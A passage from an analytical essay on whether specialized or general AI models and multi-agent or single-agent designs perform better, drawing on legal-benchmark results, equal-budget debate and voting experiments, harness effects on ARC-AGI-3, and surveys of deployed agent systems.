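The tuned Kimi model passed one more task than Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at an eleventh of the cost, though Opus met more of the individual criteria. The saving came almost entirely from replacing an expensive general model with a cheap one, since the untuned Kimi model cost even less and passed as many tasks as GPT-5.5. A pair of general models scored highest, with GLM 5.1 doing most of the work and consulting Opus less than once per task on average.

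The tuned model's lead over Anthropic didn't last. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026), in *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, a *Financial Times* article in Arabic translation, note that Anthropic had released a new Opus only days before Fireworks published its results. Harvey (2026) reported that this model, Opus 4.8, passed 10.4% of tasks, compared with 7.1% for Opus 4.7. Those figures aren't comparable with Fireworks' results, in which Opus 4.7 scored twice as high. But if Opus 4.8 had improved by the same proportion on Fireworks' sample, it would have passed about 20 tasks, compared with 15 for the tuned model.

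Harvey's third model, Tenet, followed in August 2026. Harvey and Fireworks built it from Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, using about 1,750 practice tasks and roughly 150 Nvidia B300 chips over two months. The tuning improved the model far more this time. Fireworks reports that Tenet passed 19.7% of the benchmark's held-out tasks at $5.92 per task, compared with 10.8% at $5.62 for Kimi K3. That put Tenet second overall. It also beat Kimi K3 on two other companies' tests of legal agents, which it hadn't trained on, and its legal knowledge didn't get noticeably worse. The training therefore seems to have taught it some legal work, not just how to do well on one benchmark.

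One of those outside gains came mostly from the test setup rather than the training. On corporate-law tasks from the company Mercor, Tenet scored 74.0%, while Kimi K3's published score was 58.8%. But Harvey ran Tenet with its own software and tools, and Kimi K3 scored 67.5% in the same setup, which leaves 6.5 of the 15.2 points to the training.

Three months later, general models had probably overtaken Tenet too. As of 19 November, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) lists scores for 44 models on a revised version of Harvey's benchmark. Tenet isn't listed, but Kimi K3 scores 12.9%. If Tenet kept its nine-point lead over Kimi K3, it would score about 22%, behind five general models. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.1%. Meta's Muse Ember passes 25.0% of the tasks for $0.12 each, about a fiftieth of what Tenet cost in August.

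### Which advantages last

In law, specialized models have tended to keep an advantage in accuracy for months at most, because general models improve quickly. On Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, another independent version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, passes 8.6% of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, passes 15.0% for less than half the cost. OpenAI's models improved almost as much in two months of general development as Kimi K3 did in two months of legal training.

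Developers of specialized models also start from behind, because they usually tune open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. If a developer then spends two months on training, the model's underlying abilities are about five months behind the best closed models at release, and the training has to make up for that before the model can take the lead. But this average is a poor guide to any one profession. In Vals AI's legal table, Kimi K3 is well ahead of Anthropic's newer, closed Claude Fable 5.2, which passes only 5.0% of tasks.

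A developer can avoid the delay by specializing what surrounds the model instead of the model itself. *Introducing Astra for Law* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a product that combines GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for legal work. The main addition is a search index of American cases, statutes and regulations, according to *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026). In OpenAI's own comparison on 200 legal research questions, Astra for Law got 54% right, while GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search got 38.7%. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a legal version of it in the same month, November. Artificial Analysis gives the legal version 20.8%, the highest score in its table. Astra for Law is still a general model with tools, so its success is evidence for specialized products but not for specialized models.

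Cost advantages also shrink. If prices keep falling at the rate Epoch AI estimates, Bridgewater's 13.8-fold advantage will be gone in about a year unless the firm retunes a newer base model. Harvey also cut costs by tuning a GLM model to answer the same questions about up to 10,000 documents at a time. By Harvey's own measurements, the tuned model gave better answers and much better citations than the strongest alternatives, at about a tenth of the cost.

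Private data may give specialized models their longest-lasting advantage. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor think Bridgewater's lead could outlast Harvey's because it depends on judgements that outside models don't have access to. This fits Ao and colleagues' analysis of planning, in which better reasoning cannot make up for missing information. General training cannot teach a model which articles one firm's investors find interesting unless those investors reveal it somehow.

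The investors can also convey their judgement to a general model. Their written instructions improved the frontier models by about 25 percentage points, while the tuned model beat the best of them by only 6.5 points. Tuning captured the part of their judgement that they couldn't put into words. Bridgewater's most durable asset is therefore its labelled documents, which it can reuse to tune its next model, including a frontier model if the maker allows it.

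Tenet doesn't have this protection, because Harvey used no customer data to train it. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that Harvey hired lawyers to invent disputes and grade the model's reasoning about them. The companies that make general models can hire lawyers too. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor write that these companies are already recruiting experts for this purpose.

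Harvey has also experimented with a model that learns one firm's files. It trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on an archive of about 100 million tokens of invented client records, so that the model wouldn't have to search the whole archive for every question. In Harvey's tests, the model found relevant past work about as well as frontier models, and each query cost 90% less. But a real law firm adds documents every day, so it would have to keep retraining the model or let it search for the newest ones.

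A company may want its own model even if a general one is slightly better. As The Next Web points out, Harvey pays a rival whenever it uses a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for a customer. Tenet makes Harvey less dependent on these rivals but may make it dependent on Moonshot, whose licence for Kimi K3 requires larger companies to make a separate agreement if they sell access to models built on it.

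## Experiments comparing one AI agent with several

Bridgewater and Harvey changed what a model had learned, whereas experiments on structure usually keep the model the same and compare one agent with several.

These comparisons are easy to get wrong because several agents make more model calls than one. In a common design called debate, the agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 calls. If they beat an agent that answered once, the improvement may have come from the discussion or from the extra computation alone.

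One way to find out is to spend the extra calls on a vote among separate answers, without discussion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives results for all three methods from a 2025 experiment by Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues, averaged over 14 model-test pairs.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 0.670 |
| Vote over five separate answers | 0.747 |
| Debate among five agents | 0.715 |

Debate was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a single answer. A vote on the answers that the five agents gave before debating was about 3 points more accurate than debate and required less computation.

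The budgets in this example didn't need to be equal, because the method with the smaller budget won. If debate had won, we could credit the discussion only after comparing it with a vote that had at least as large a budget. Few researchers manage to equalize everything, so this rule is useful for most of the experiments below.

### Results at equal budgets

*PACE*, from November 2026, applies the rule to nine published studies with 516 multi-agent configurations. The multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single-agent baselines that took several samples or had a matched budget, and they did not score higher in 74% of these comparisons. In 123 cases, a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer and could also be compared with several samples. The advantage disappeared in 53 of these cases, but in most of the 53 it had been small enough to be noise.

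The average describes only these nine studies, not how often teams help in general. Six of the nine were sceptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the configurations. The loss also depended on the baseline. It was 5.1 points against sampled answers but only 1.2 points against baselines with a matched resource, which just two studies had. Inventors of multi-agent methods may overstate the benefits. One research team reported a gain of 8.9 points over its own baselines, but a later audit found a loss of 2.4 points for the same method.

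Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. On 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, five copies debating for three rounds got 56.7% right and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 separate answers got 58.1% right with about 14,000 tokens per question. The difference is within the margin of error, but debate is unlikely to be better by more than about 3.5 points. After debating, all five agents agreed on the same wrong answer in 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% when five answers were produced separately.

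Another part of the test divided the evidence among the agents, which should favour discussion. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. They all saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. The agents chose the right candidate 18.2% of the time when they debated, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 separate answers at nearly the same cost.

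Debate clearly beat voting, but random guessing would have scored 25%, and one agent with all the evidence scored 92.5% with about a thirtieth of the tokens. The agents rarely pooled what they knew, with every agent mentioning all of its private criteria in only 6% of cases. They even did better (24.8%) when they received messages about other questions in place of one another's real messages, apparently because the agents kept repeating the wrong candidate's name in the real ones.

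Tran and Kiela controlled the budget more directly. They gave one agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning, excluding the question and the final answer. The questions came from the FRAMES and MuSiQue datasets and required linking several facts, such as identifying a film's director and then finding the director's birthplace. They tested four models from three families: Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5. The table gives average accuracy for all models and both datasets.

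| Thinking tokens | One agent | Steps in sequence | Parallel subtasks | Different roles | Debate | Several answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, no system had room to reason usefully. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, but its lead over the best team shrank from 3 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 at 10,000. The claim in the paper's title, that single agents outperform teams, therefore fits small budgets better than large ones. Results also varied by model. On MuSiQue with 10,000 tokens, the DeepSeek model scored 41.7% alone and at most 36.0% in a team, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.8% alone and 45.8% in a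 debate, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

The budgets were upper limits, and a single Gemini call often used far fewer thinking tokens than it was allowed. With a budget of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly twice as much in a sequential team as it did alone. The team still did worse, correctly answering 72 questions that the single agent missed but missing 124 that the single agent got right. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to the right one. But it also strayed from the question, and in 23 cases it wrote the right answer in an intermediate step but left it out of the final response.

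Tran and Kiela found an exception when they damaged the text that Qwen3 had to read. The single agent was ahead when 30% of the tokens were masked or replaced by random ones, but the sequential team was ahead at 70%. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences didn't produce the same reversal. The experiment is good evidence that a team can cope better with misleading text, but real documents seldom have 70% of their words scrambled, so it doesn't show how bad ordinary files have to be before a team does better.

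### Tasks that divide well

The best evidence for teams comes from tasks that split into independent parts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work that require tools. They compared one agent with four team designs: agents that work separately, agents that debate, agents under an orchestrator, and an orchestrated team whose members can also talk to each other. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

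| Task | One agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

In the financial tasks, a single agent worked through news and company filings one after another without examining any of them in depth. An orchestrated team could assign regulation and news to one agent, filings to another and business operations to a third, then combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks involved crafting objects, where each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another did the crafting and a third checked an inventory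 that all of them could already see.

Kim and colleagues gave every system the same maximum number of steps, but the teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. A shortage of tokens therefore doesn't explain the teams' losses. Their gain on financial tasks is harder to interpret, because some of it may be due to the extra tokens. Even the worst design, in which the agents never communicated and the system simply joined their reports, improved on the single agent by 57%, so most of the gain required no discussion.

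Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. Gains plausibly shrink when there is less left to improve, but 45% isn't a sharp limit. The single agent completed 62.9% of the office tasks, and debate between agents still raised that slightly. It completed only 34.4% of the command-line tasks, yet adding an orchestrator lowered the success rate. On financial research, OpenAI's models rose from 46.5% with a single agent to 79% with an orchestrator. The effects of a high starting score and of sequential work are also hard to separate with only six kinds of task, since the Minecraft tasks had both. The full statistical model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates.

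The paper reports that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

### Long tasks

In October 2026 Anchan and Sen tested whether they could predict when dividing a task among agents helps, using the ledger task from their model of handoffs. The task was to keep a running balance through as many as 100 transactions. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, such as a reversal of a deposit made up to twelve steps before. They compared a single agent, which handled a whole ledger in one growing conversation, with a divided system, in which a fresh agent took over every five transactions with a note from the previous agent. Both systems ran gpt-oss-20b, a small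 open-weight model from OpenAI.

Anchan and Sen separately measured how accuracy fell as the context grew and how much information was lost in the notes. From these measurements, they calculated that dividing the work among several agents should start to outperform using one at about 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. They also predicted how many ledgers each system would process without a mistake, leaving out percentage fees because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too.

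| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Divided, predicted | Divided, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The predictions were never off by more than 9 points, which is impressive for such a simple model, though the researchers chose their method of analysis only after all the runs had finished. Extra computation doesn't explain the result on the longest ledgers, where both systems wrote about 10,000 tokens and the single agent read ten times as many tokens as the divided system because it reread its whole conversation at every step. On the shortest ledgers, however, the divided system wrote twice as much as the single agent.

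The same small model behaved differently when the extra context was irrelevant. Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated prose in front of arithmetic problems, and the model got the arithmetic wrong about as often as before (6.0% versus 5.5%). But as the text grew longer, the model more often failed to follow an instruction at the start of the prompt to put the answer on a separate line. It left out that line 25.5% of the time with the longest text and never with the shortest. A person reading the answers would hardly notice, but a program that looks for the line would fail on about a quarter of them.

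In an experiment by Prathyusha Jwalapuram and colleagues, which Anchan and Sen describe, a more capable model gained even more from dividing the work among agents. The task hid several investors' transactions in long price tables. An expert designed a system that gave each investor separate agents for extracting the figures and doing the calculations. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57.0 with a vote over several answers and 96.5 with the expert's system, which cost only 16% more. Six frameworks that automatically design teams of agents gained at most 6.6 points, at two to five times the cost. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the two GPT-5 systems had different tools, so dividing the work may not account for the whole 39.5-point gain.

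In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided a Towers of Hanoi puzzle as finely as possible, with each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, making only one of the 1,048,575 moves. The system repeated each call until one answer led every other by three votes, and it threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since those were more often wrong.

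The arithmetic of voting explains why this works. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability ε, errors are independent, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The probability that a wrong answer reaches a lead of *k* votes first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − ε)/ε)ᵏ)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, accepting an answer only when it leads by three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion. The chance of any mistake in a million moves is then about 0.1%, whereas without voting a mistake would be practically certain. In the experiment, errors weren't completely independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting, but the system made no mistakes.

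Meyerson and colleagues concede that a short program could solve the puzzle. They also supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to work one out. The method requires steps defined in advance and answers that a program can compare exactly, so it might work for payroll but wouldn't work for writing a legal memo.

### Specialists or just more agents

The agents in all these experiments were copies of one model, though some had different instructions. Two other experiments from 2026 come closer to testing specialists.

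In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as an orchestrator. It directed three helpers: one searched the web, one ran code and one read files. The researchers compared this team with single agents that used the same tools themselves.

| Test | 8B agent alone | 8B team | 32B agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
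| GAIA (assistant tasks with tools) | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue (chained facts) | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| HLE (expert questions) | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The team matched an agent four times its size on GAIA, but the small agent had nearly done so alone. Dividing the work helped more in mathematics and science. But the team, unlike the single agents, had an organized memory that kept its context short, so the improvement may come from the memory and not from the helpers. Without written reasoning, the team took 7.9 seconds per question, compared with 32.9 for the large agent.

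When the orchestrator reasoned before acting, small helpers worked almost as well as large ones. The team scored 23.0% on GAIA with helpers of 1.7 or 8 billion parameters and 23.6% with helpers of 32 billion. This fits a system in which one capable general model directs small helpers, though these helpers were specialized only in the tools they had.

In Qi, Su and colleagues' *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents compete for work in a market. At each step, agents bid for the right to act if they consider themselves suited to the situation. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward its action earns. Every agent also pays rent. The system removes agents that go bankrupt and creates new ones by varying the instructions of the richest agents or correcting the instructions of those that failed.

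Qi and colleagues added a generalist with every tool to a market for financial questions, where each of its competitors had only one tool. The generalist's line of agents grew briefly after 11 or 12 tasks, then shrank back to a single agent, while the specialists in company filings and web search grew to between five and eight agents. The researchers think the generalist's instructions became too diluted because they had to cover so many jobs.

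This is an interesting result about roles, but weak evidence against general models, because the generalist and the specialists all ran on the same general model, and surviving in this market isn't the same as giving the best answers. The whole population averaged 52.5% on the financial questions, compared with 45.0% for one agent with every tool, but the experiment didn't equalize their budgets. In mathematics, the paper highlights a population of Llama agents that scored 57.0%, above the 51.9% of a complete agent, but this was the population's best run, and its average was 43.9%.

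A test on chip design separates the two questions better. Designs were scored on energy use multiplied by running time, so lower was better. A specialized optimization method scored 80.2, a single general agent 43.1 and the market 39.3. The general model therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the market's improvement over the specialized method, and dividing the work for the rest.

The table summarizes what each experiment varied.

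| Experiment | How the agents differed | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debate test | Not at all, or in their evidence | Number of agents and discussion |
| Tran and Kiela | Instructions | Number of agents, assigned roles |
| Kim and colleagues | Subtasks | Number of agents and coordination |
| Ledger | Position in the task | Division |
| Million-step puzzle | Position in the task | Division and voting |
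| Żywot and colleagues | Tools, and sometimes size | Division and specialized tools |
| Economy of Minds | Tools and instructions | Specialized roles |

None of these experiments tests a team of models trained separately for different jobs, which is what many advocates of compound systems have in mind. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed two general models, Llama and Qwen, hoping they would make different mistakes. The models did make different mistakes, but mixing them made voting only 0.3 points more accurate.

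### From small models to frontier agents

The strongest models in Kim and colleagues' main tests were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Several of the other experiments used models that can run on a single graphics card. The frontier agents of late 2026 are far more capable and often work for hours with tools, while Tran and Kiela's agents answered short questions without tools.

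Comparisons need a fair baseline and extra calls add cost whatever the model, but the thresholds at which several agents help depend on the model. In the ledger experiment, dividing the work helped from about 10 transactions because gpt-oss-20b got worse so quickly as its context grew. It failed 2.7% of steps with less than 2,000 tokens of context and 71% with more than 36,000. A model that handles long contexts better would need a longer ledger before division helped. A single agent probably now scores well above 45% on many tasks where it scored below that in 2025, so the same teams should help less on those tasks. When Tran and Kiela tried several generations of Gemini, both the single agent and the multi-agent system did better with stronger models, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead.

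But better models can also make better teams. In Jwalapuram and colleagues' investor task, the expert's design raised the older GPT-4o's score by 0.5 points, gpt-oss-120b's by 10 and GPT-5's by 39.5. Anchan and Sen explain that a fresh context can't make up for a model's failures at the individual steps. A frontier model might also be much better than Llama 3.1 8B at sharing information that only it has with the other agents, in which case the split-evidence test would underestimate how well today's teams perform.

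The equal-budget results are a fairly good guide to short questions, but a much weaker one to projects that take an agent all day. For short questions, a company should try sampling and voting before it builds a team of agents. A fair test on long projects would let the single agent save its work and clear its context as it goes. It would also measure time as well as tokens, because three agents researching three companies at once can finish sooner than one agent, even if they use more tokens.

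## How deployed AI systems are built

Companies were selling compound systems well before researchers ran most of these experiments. In a February 2024 essay on the blog of Berkeley's AI research group, Zaharia and colleagues claimed that the best AI results increasingly came from systems with several components, and that this would remain true as models improved. They also cited Databricks' finding that 60% of applications built on language models looked up documents for the model to read and 30% used chains of several steps, but they didn't say how Databricks had chosen the applications.

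Their first reason was that redesigning a system can be cheaper than training a better model. In their hypothetical example, the best model solves 30% of programming contest problems. Tripling its training budget raises that to 35%, while generating many answers with the existing model and testing them raises it to 80%. They also pointed out that a trained model can't know today's news or which files a particular user may open, so developers have to supply that information. Filters and citations make a system easier to control and trust. Finally, each model had one price and one level of quality, but a code suggestion has to be almost free, while a client might pay several dollars for a correct legal opinion.

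### What has moved into the model

Developers have since trained models to do much of this work themselves. The essay's examples included Medprompt, Microsoft's procedure for answering medical exam questions with GPT-4. It searched a database for similar questions, added worked reasoning to each one, had GPT-4 write up to 11 answers, and then chose among them. Reasoning models now work through a problem step by step without being shown examples, because developers rewarded them for doing so in training. Models also determine when to search the web or run code, and o3 learned to check its own programs. Zaharia and colleagues had left open whether ordinary code or a model should direct a compound system, and in many newer systems a model directs it.

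This weakens their first and last reasons, because some of the gain from redesigning a system now comes with the model, and a customer can buy several levels of quality from one model by changing how long it reasons. The other two reasons have held up better. A model can't learn from training what a customer's files contained this morning, and a company still wants permission checks that the model can't override.

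Ordinary software can also remain more reliable than a model. Anthropic's *agents in biology* describes a test in which agents had to retrieve genetic sequences from a database that virologists use. Even the strongest models weren't accurate enough to build a dataset with. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the researchers added gget virus, a conventional program that retrieves the data by fixed rules.

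### Inside four current systems

Claude's research feature is a multi-agent system, which Anthropic describes in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). A lead agent reads the user's question, writes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts off the context at 200,000 tokens. It then creates several subagents and gives each one part of the question. The subagents search at the same time, judge what they find and report back. The lead agent combines their reports and decides whether to create more subagents. When it has enough information, another agent matches the claims in the final report to their sources. At the time, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents ran on the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.

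Opus and Sonnet are both general models, and the subagents Anthropic calls specialized differ only in their instructions and tools. The system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own research test. For example, it could list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly and failed. That task is easily divided by company.

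The team used more tokens than the single agent in this comparison. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic also thought most programming was a poor fit for a team, because fewer of its subtasks can run in parallel.

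A much larger search in 2026 used a single model throughout. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. For each task, one agent running Claude Mythos 5 did the work and a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. In 21.5 hours, they ran 949 sessions and used 215.6 million tokens, or about 227,000 per session. They narrowed the database to about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and sent 19 reports to people.

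An agent made the discovery while following a side lead. It noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA beside an unusual enzyme, counted the repeats, and compared them with known systems before filing its report. The system ran so many sessions that it could pursue leads like this one, but nobody knows whether fewer, longer sessions would also have led to the discovery.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen on a similar unpublished finding, suspects that people guided the search more than that. The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve, but not the system's design, in which copies of one general model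 divided up the search.

Anthropic had Claude use specialized models to design small proteins that bind to a target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran existing open-source models to design and fold the proteins, and screened the results. Among these models, RFdiffusion generates protein shapes, and ProteinMPNN proposes amino acid sequences that should fold into a given shape. Claude, the general model, still needed extensive instructions and computing power. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports roughly 16,000 words of written instructions and an allowance of up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously for a 48-hour session.

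Coding agents are often closer to a monolithic design. In OpenAI's Codex, for example, one model reads the files, edits them, runs the program and uses the error messages to decide on its next edit. Developers call the software that runs this loop a *harness*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model and a faster Codex harness together complete web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous model and harness. OpenAI changed both at once, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. Another company, Cognition, put the new model into the harness of its own coding agent, Devin, on launch day.

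| System | General models | Specialized models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's research feature | Opus 4 directing copies of Sonnet 4 | None |
| Enzyme search | Copies of Mythos 5 | None |
| Protein design | Opus 4.8 or a preview of Mythos | Protein design and folding models |
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | None |

Specialized models appear in work on molecular structures rather than text, as the earlier comparisons suggest they should. Routing tasks between models doesn't require specialists. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and the cheaper Sol for everyday work, and both are general models. FrugalGPT, a research routing system cited by Zaharia and colleagues, matched the quality of the best single service at up to 90% lower cost.

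### How much the harness matters

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

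| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

The adapted setup was cheaper as well as better, presumably because the model didn't have to work things out again. A later model narrowed the gap but didn't close it. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's November results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapted one.

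The adapted setup improves the model's memory without adding a second model or any knowledge of the games. In the standard setup, each request is in effect a handoff from the model to itself through notes, and the model loses whatever it didn't write down. This is the handoff loss in Anchan and Sen's theory. A team of agents could therefore beat a single agent simply because the single agent has a poor memory, and a better harness might remove the team's advantage.

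The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role, though. Frontier models scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, a larger gain than the 37 points the adapted setup added.

Harnesses have confused comparisons between models before. In an early comparison, Google's Gemini scored 90.0% by sampling 32 answers per question, while GPT-4 scored 86.4% with a simpler method. Gemini scored 83.7% when tested with that simpler method.

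The ARC-AGI-3 result also suggests a drawback of mixing models from different companies. Outsiders cannot read OpenAI's preserved reasoning, so a developer who passes a half-finished task to another company's model has to rely on a written summary. This gives some support to Christensen's view that tightly integrated products do best on the hardest work.

### What developers use

The best academic evidence on ordinary companies comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use. They also received 306 responses to an online survey, including 86 about agents at one of those stages.

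Of the 22 survey respondents who answered the question about their deployed agents' models, 13 (59%) had agents that used several. Even if those 22 were a random sample, the true share could be between about 39% and 77%. The sample wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues recruited mainly through Berkeley events, an online Berkeley course and their own professional networks. Zaharia, who wrote the compound-systems essay, also helped lead the survey.

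The interviews are more useful because they include the teams' reasons. Ten of the 20 teams combined models. One team sent simple subtasks to a smaller model to save money. Two voice products joined a language model to a speech model, and three scientific products paired a general model with chemistry models. Another team kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade would have broken its workflow. So only some of these systems divide work among specialized models, and at least one combines models just for compatibility.

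Most teams used general models as they came:

| Choice | Teams out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Models without further training | 14 |
| Fine-tuning on examples, always or for some clients | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 |
| Closed models | 17 |
| Workflows with steps fixed in advance | 16 |

Four of the five teams that fine-tuned on examples also used untuned models. The teams that avoided tuning said it took a lot of work, which they would have to repeat whenever the underlying model changed. This repeated work is the retuning cost in the economic models. Price mattered less than one might expect because running a frontier model cost very little compared with the doctors or engineers whose time it saved. Tuning was more common where speed mattered, and three of the four teams with a strict time limit used it.

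These numbers count teams rather than usage, and they predate the cheap open-weight models of 2026. One team that processes millions of documents with a small tuned model could generate more tokens than the other 19 combined. I know of no public survey that measures what share of usage in 2026 goes to small or fine-tuned models.

### Why popular designs may not be the best ones

Few of these teams had compared their design with an alternative. Fifteen of the 20 had no formal set of test tasks and relied on user feedback or trying two versions with real users. In the survey, only 39% had compared their agent with existing software or people doing the work. The teams' design choices are good evidence of what is practical to build and maintain, but much weaker evidence of what performs best.

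Pan and colleagues found that teams often gave up capability for control so that they could catch an agent's mistakes. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The sample leaves out products that failed before reaching a pilot, so we can't tell whether simple designs succeed more often or developers just try them more often.

Business rivalry can outweigh quality when companies choose a supplier. The economist Christian Catalini, writing in the Korean newspaper *Herald Business* in September 2026, recalls that Walmart told some technology suppliers in 2017 not to run its work on Amazon's cloud. Walmart didn't want to fund its most dangerous competitor, though it had no complaint about the cloud itself. Catalini thinks companies first tried open-weight models to save money but keep using them for control, especially now that the AI labs sell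 their own products for finance, law and medicine. If a bank leaves OpenAI for this reason, its decision isn't evidence of which model reads loan applications better.

A design may also be rare for reasons other than poor performance. Only one of the 20 teams had trained a model by reinforcement learning, yet Bridgewater's model, which was trained that way, beat the frontier models at the firm's own task. The training required labelled documents that most companies don't have.

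### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

A general model could also become dominant because of its maker's costs, even if other designs worked just as well. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has the features of a *natural monopoly*, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

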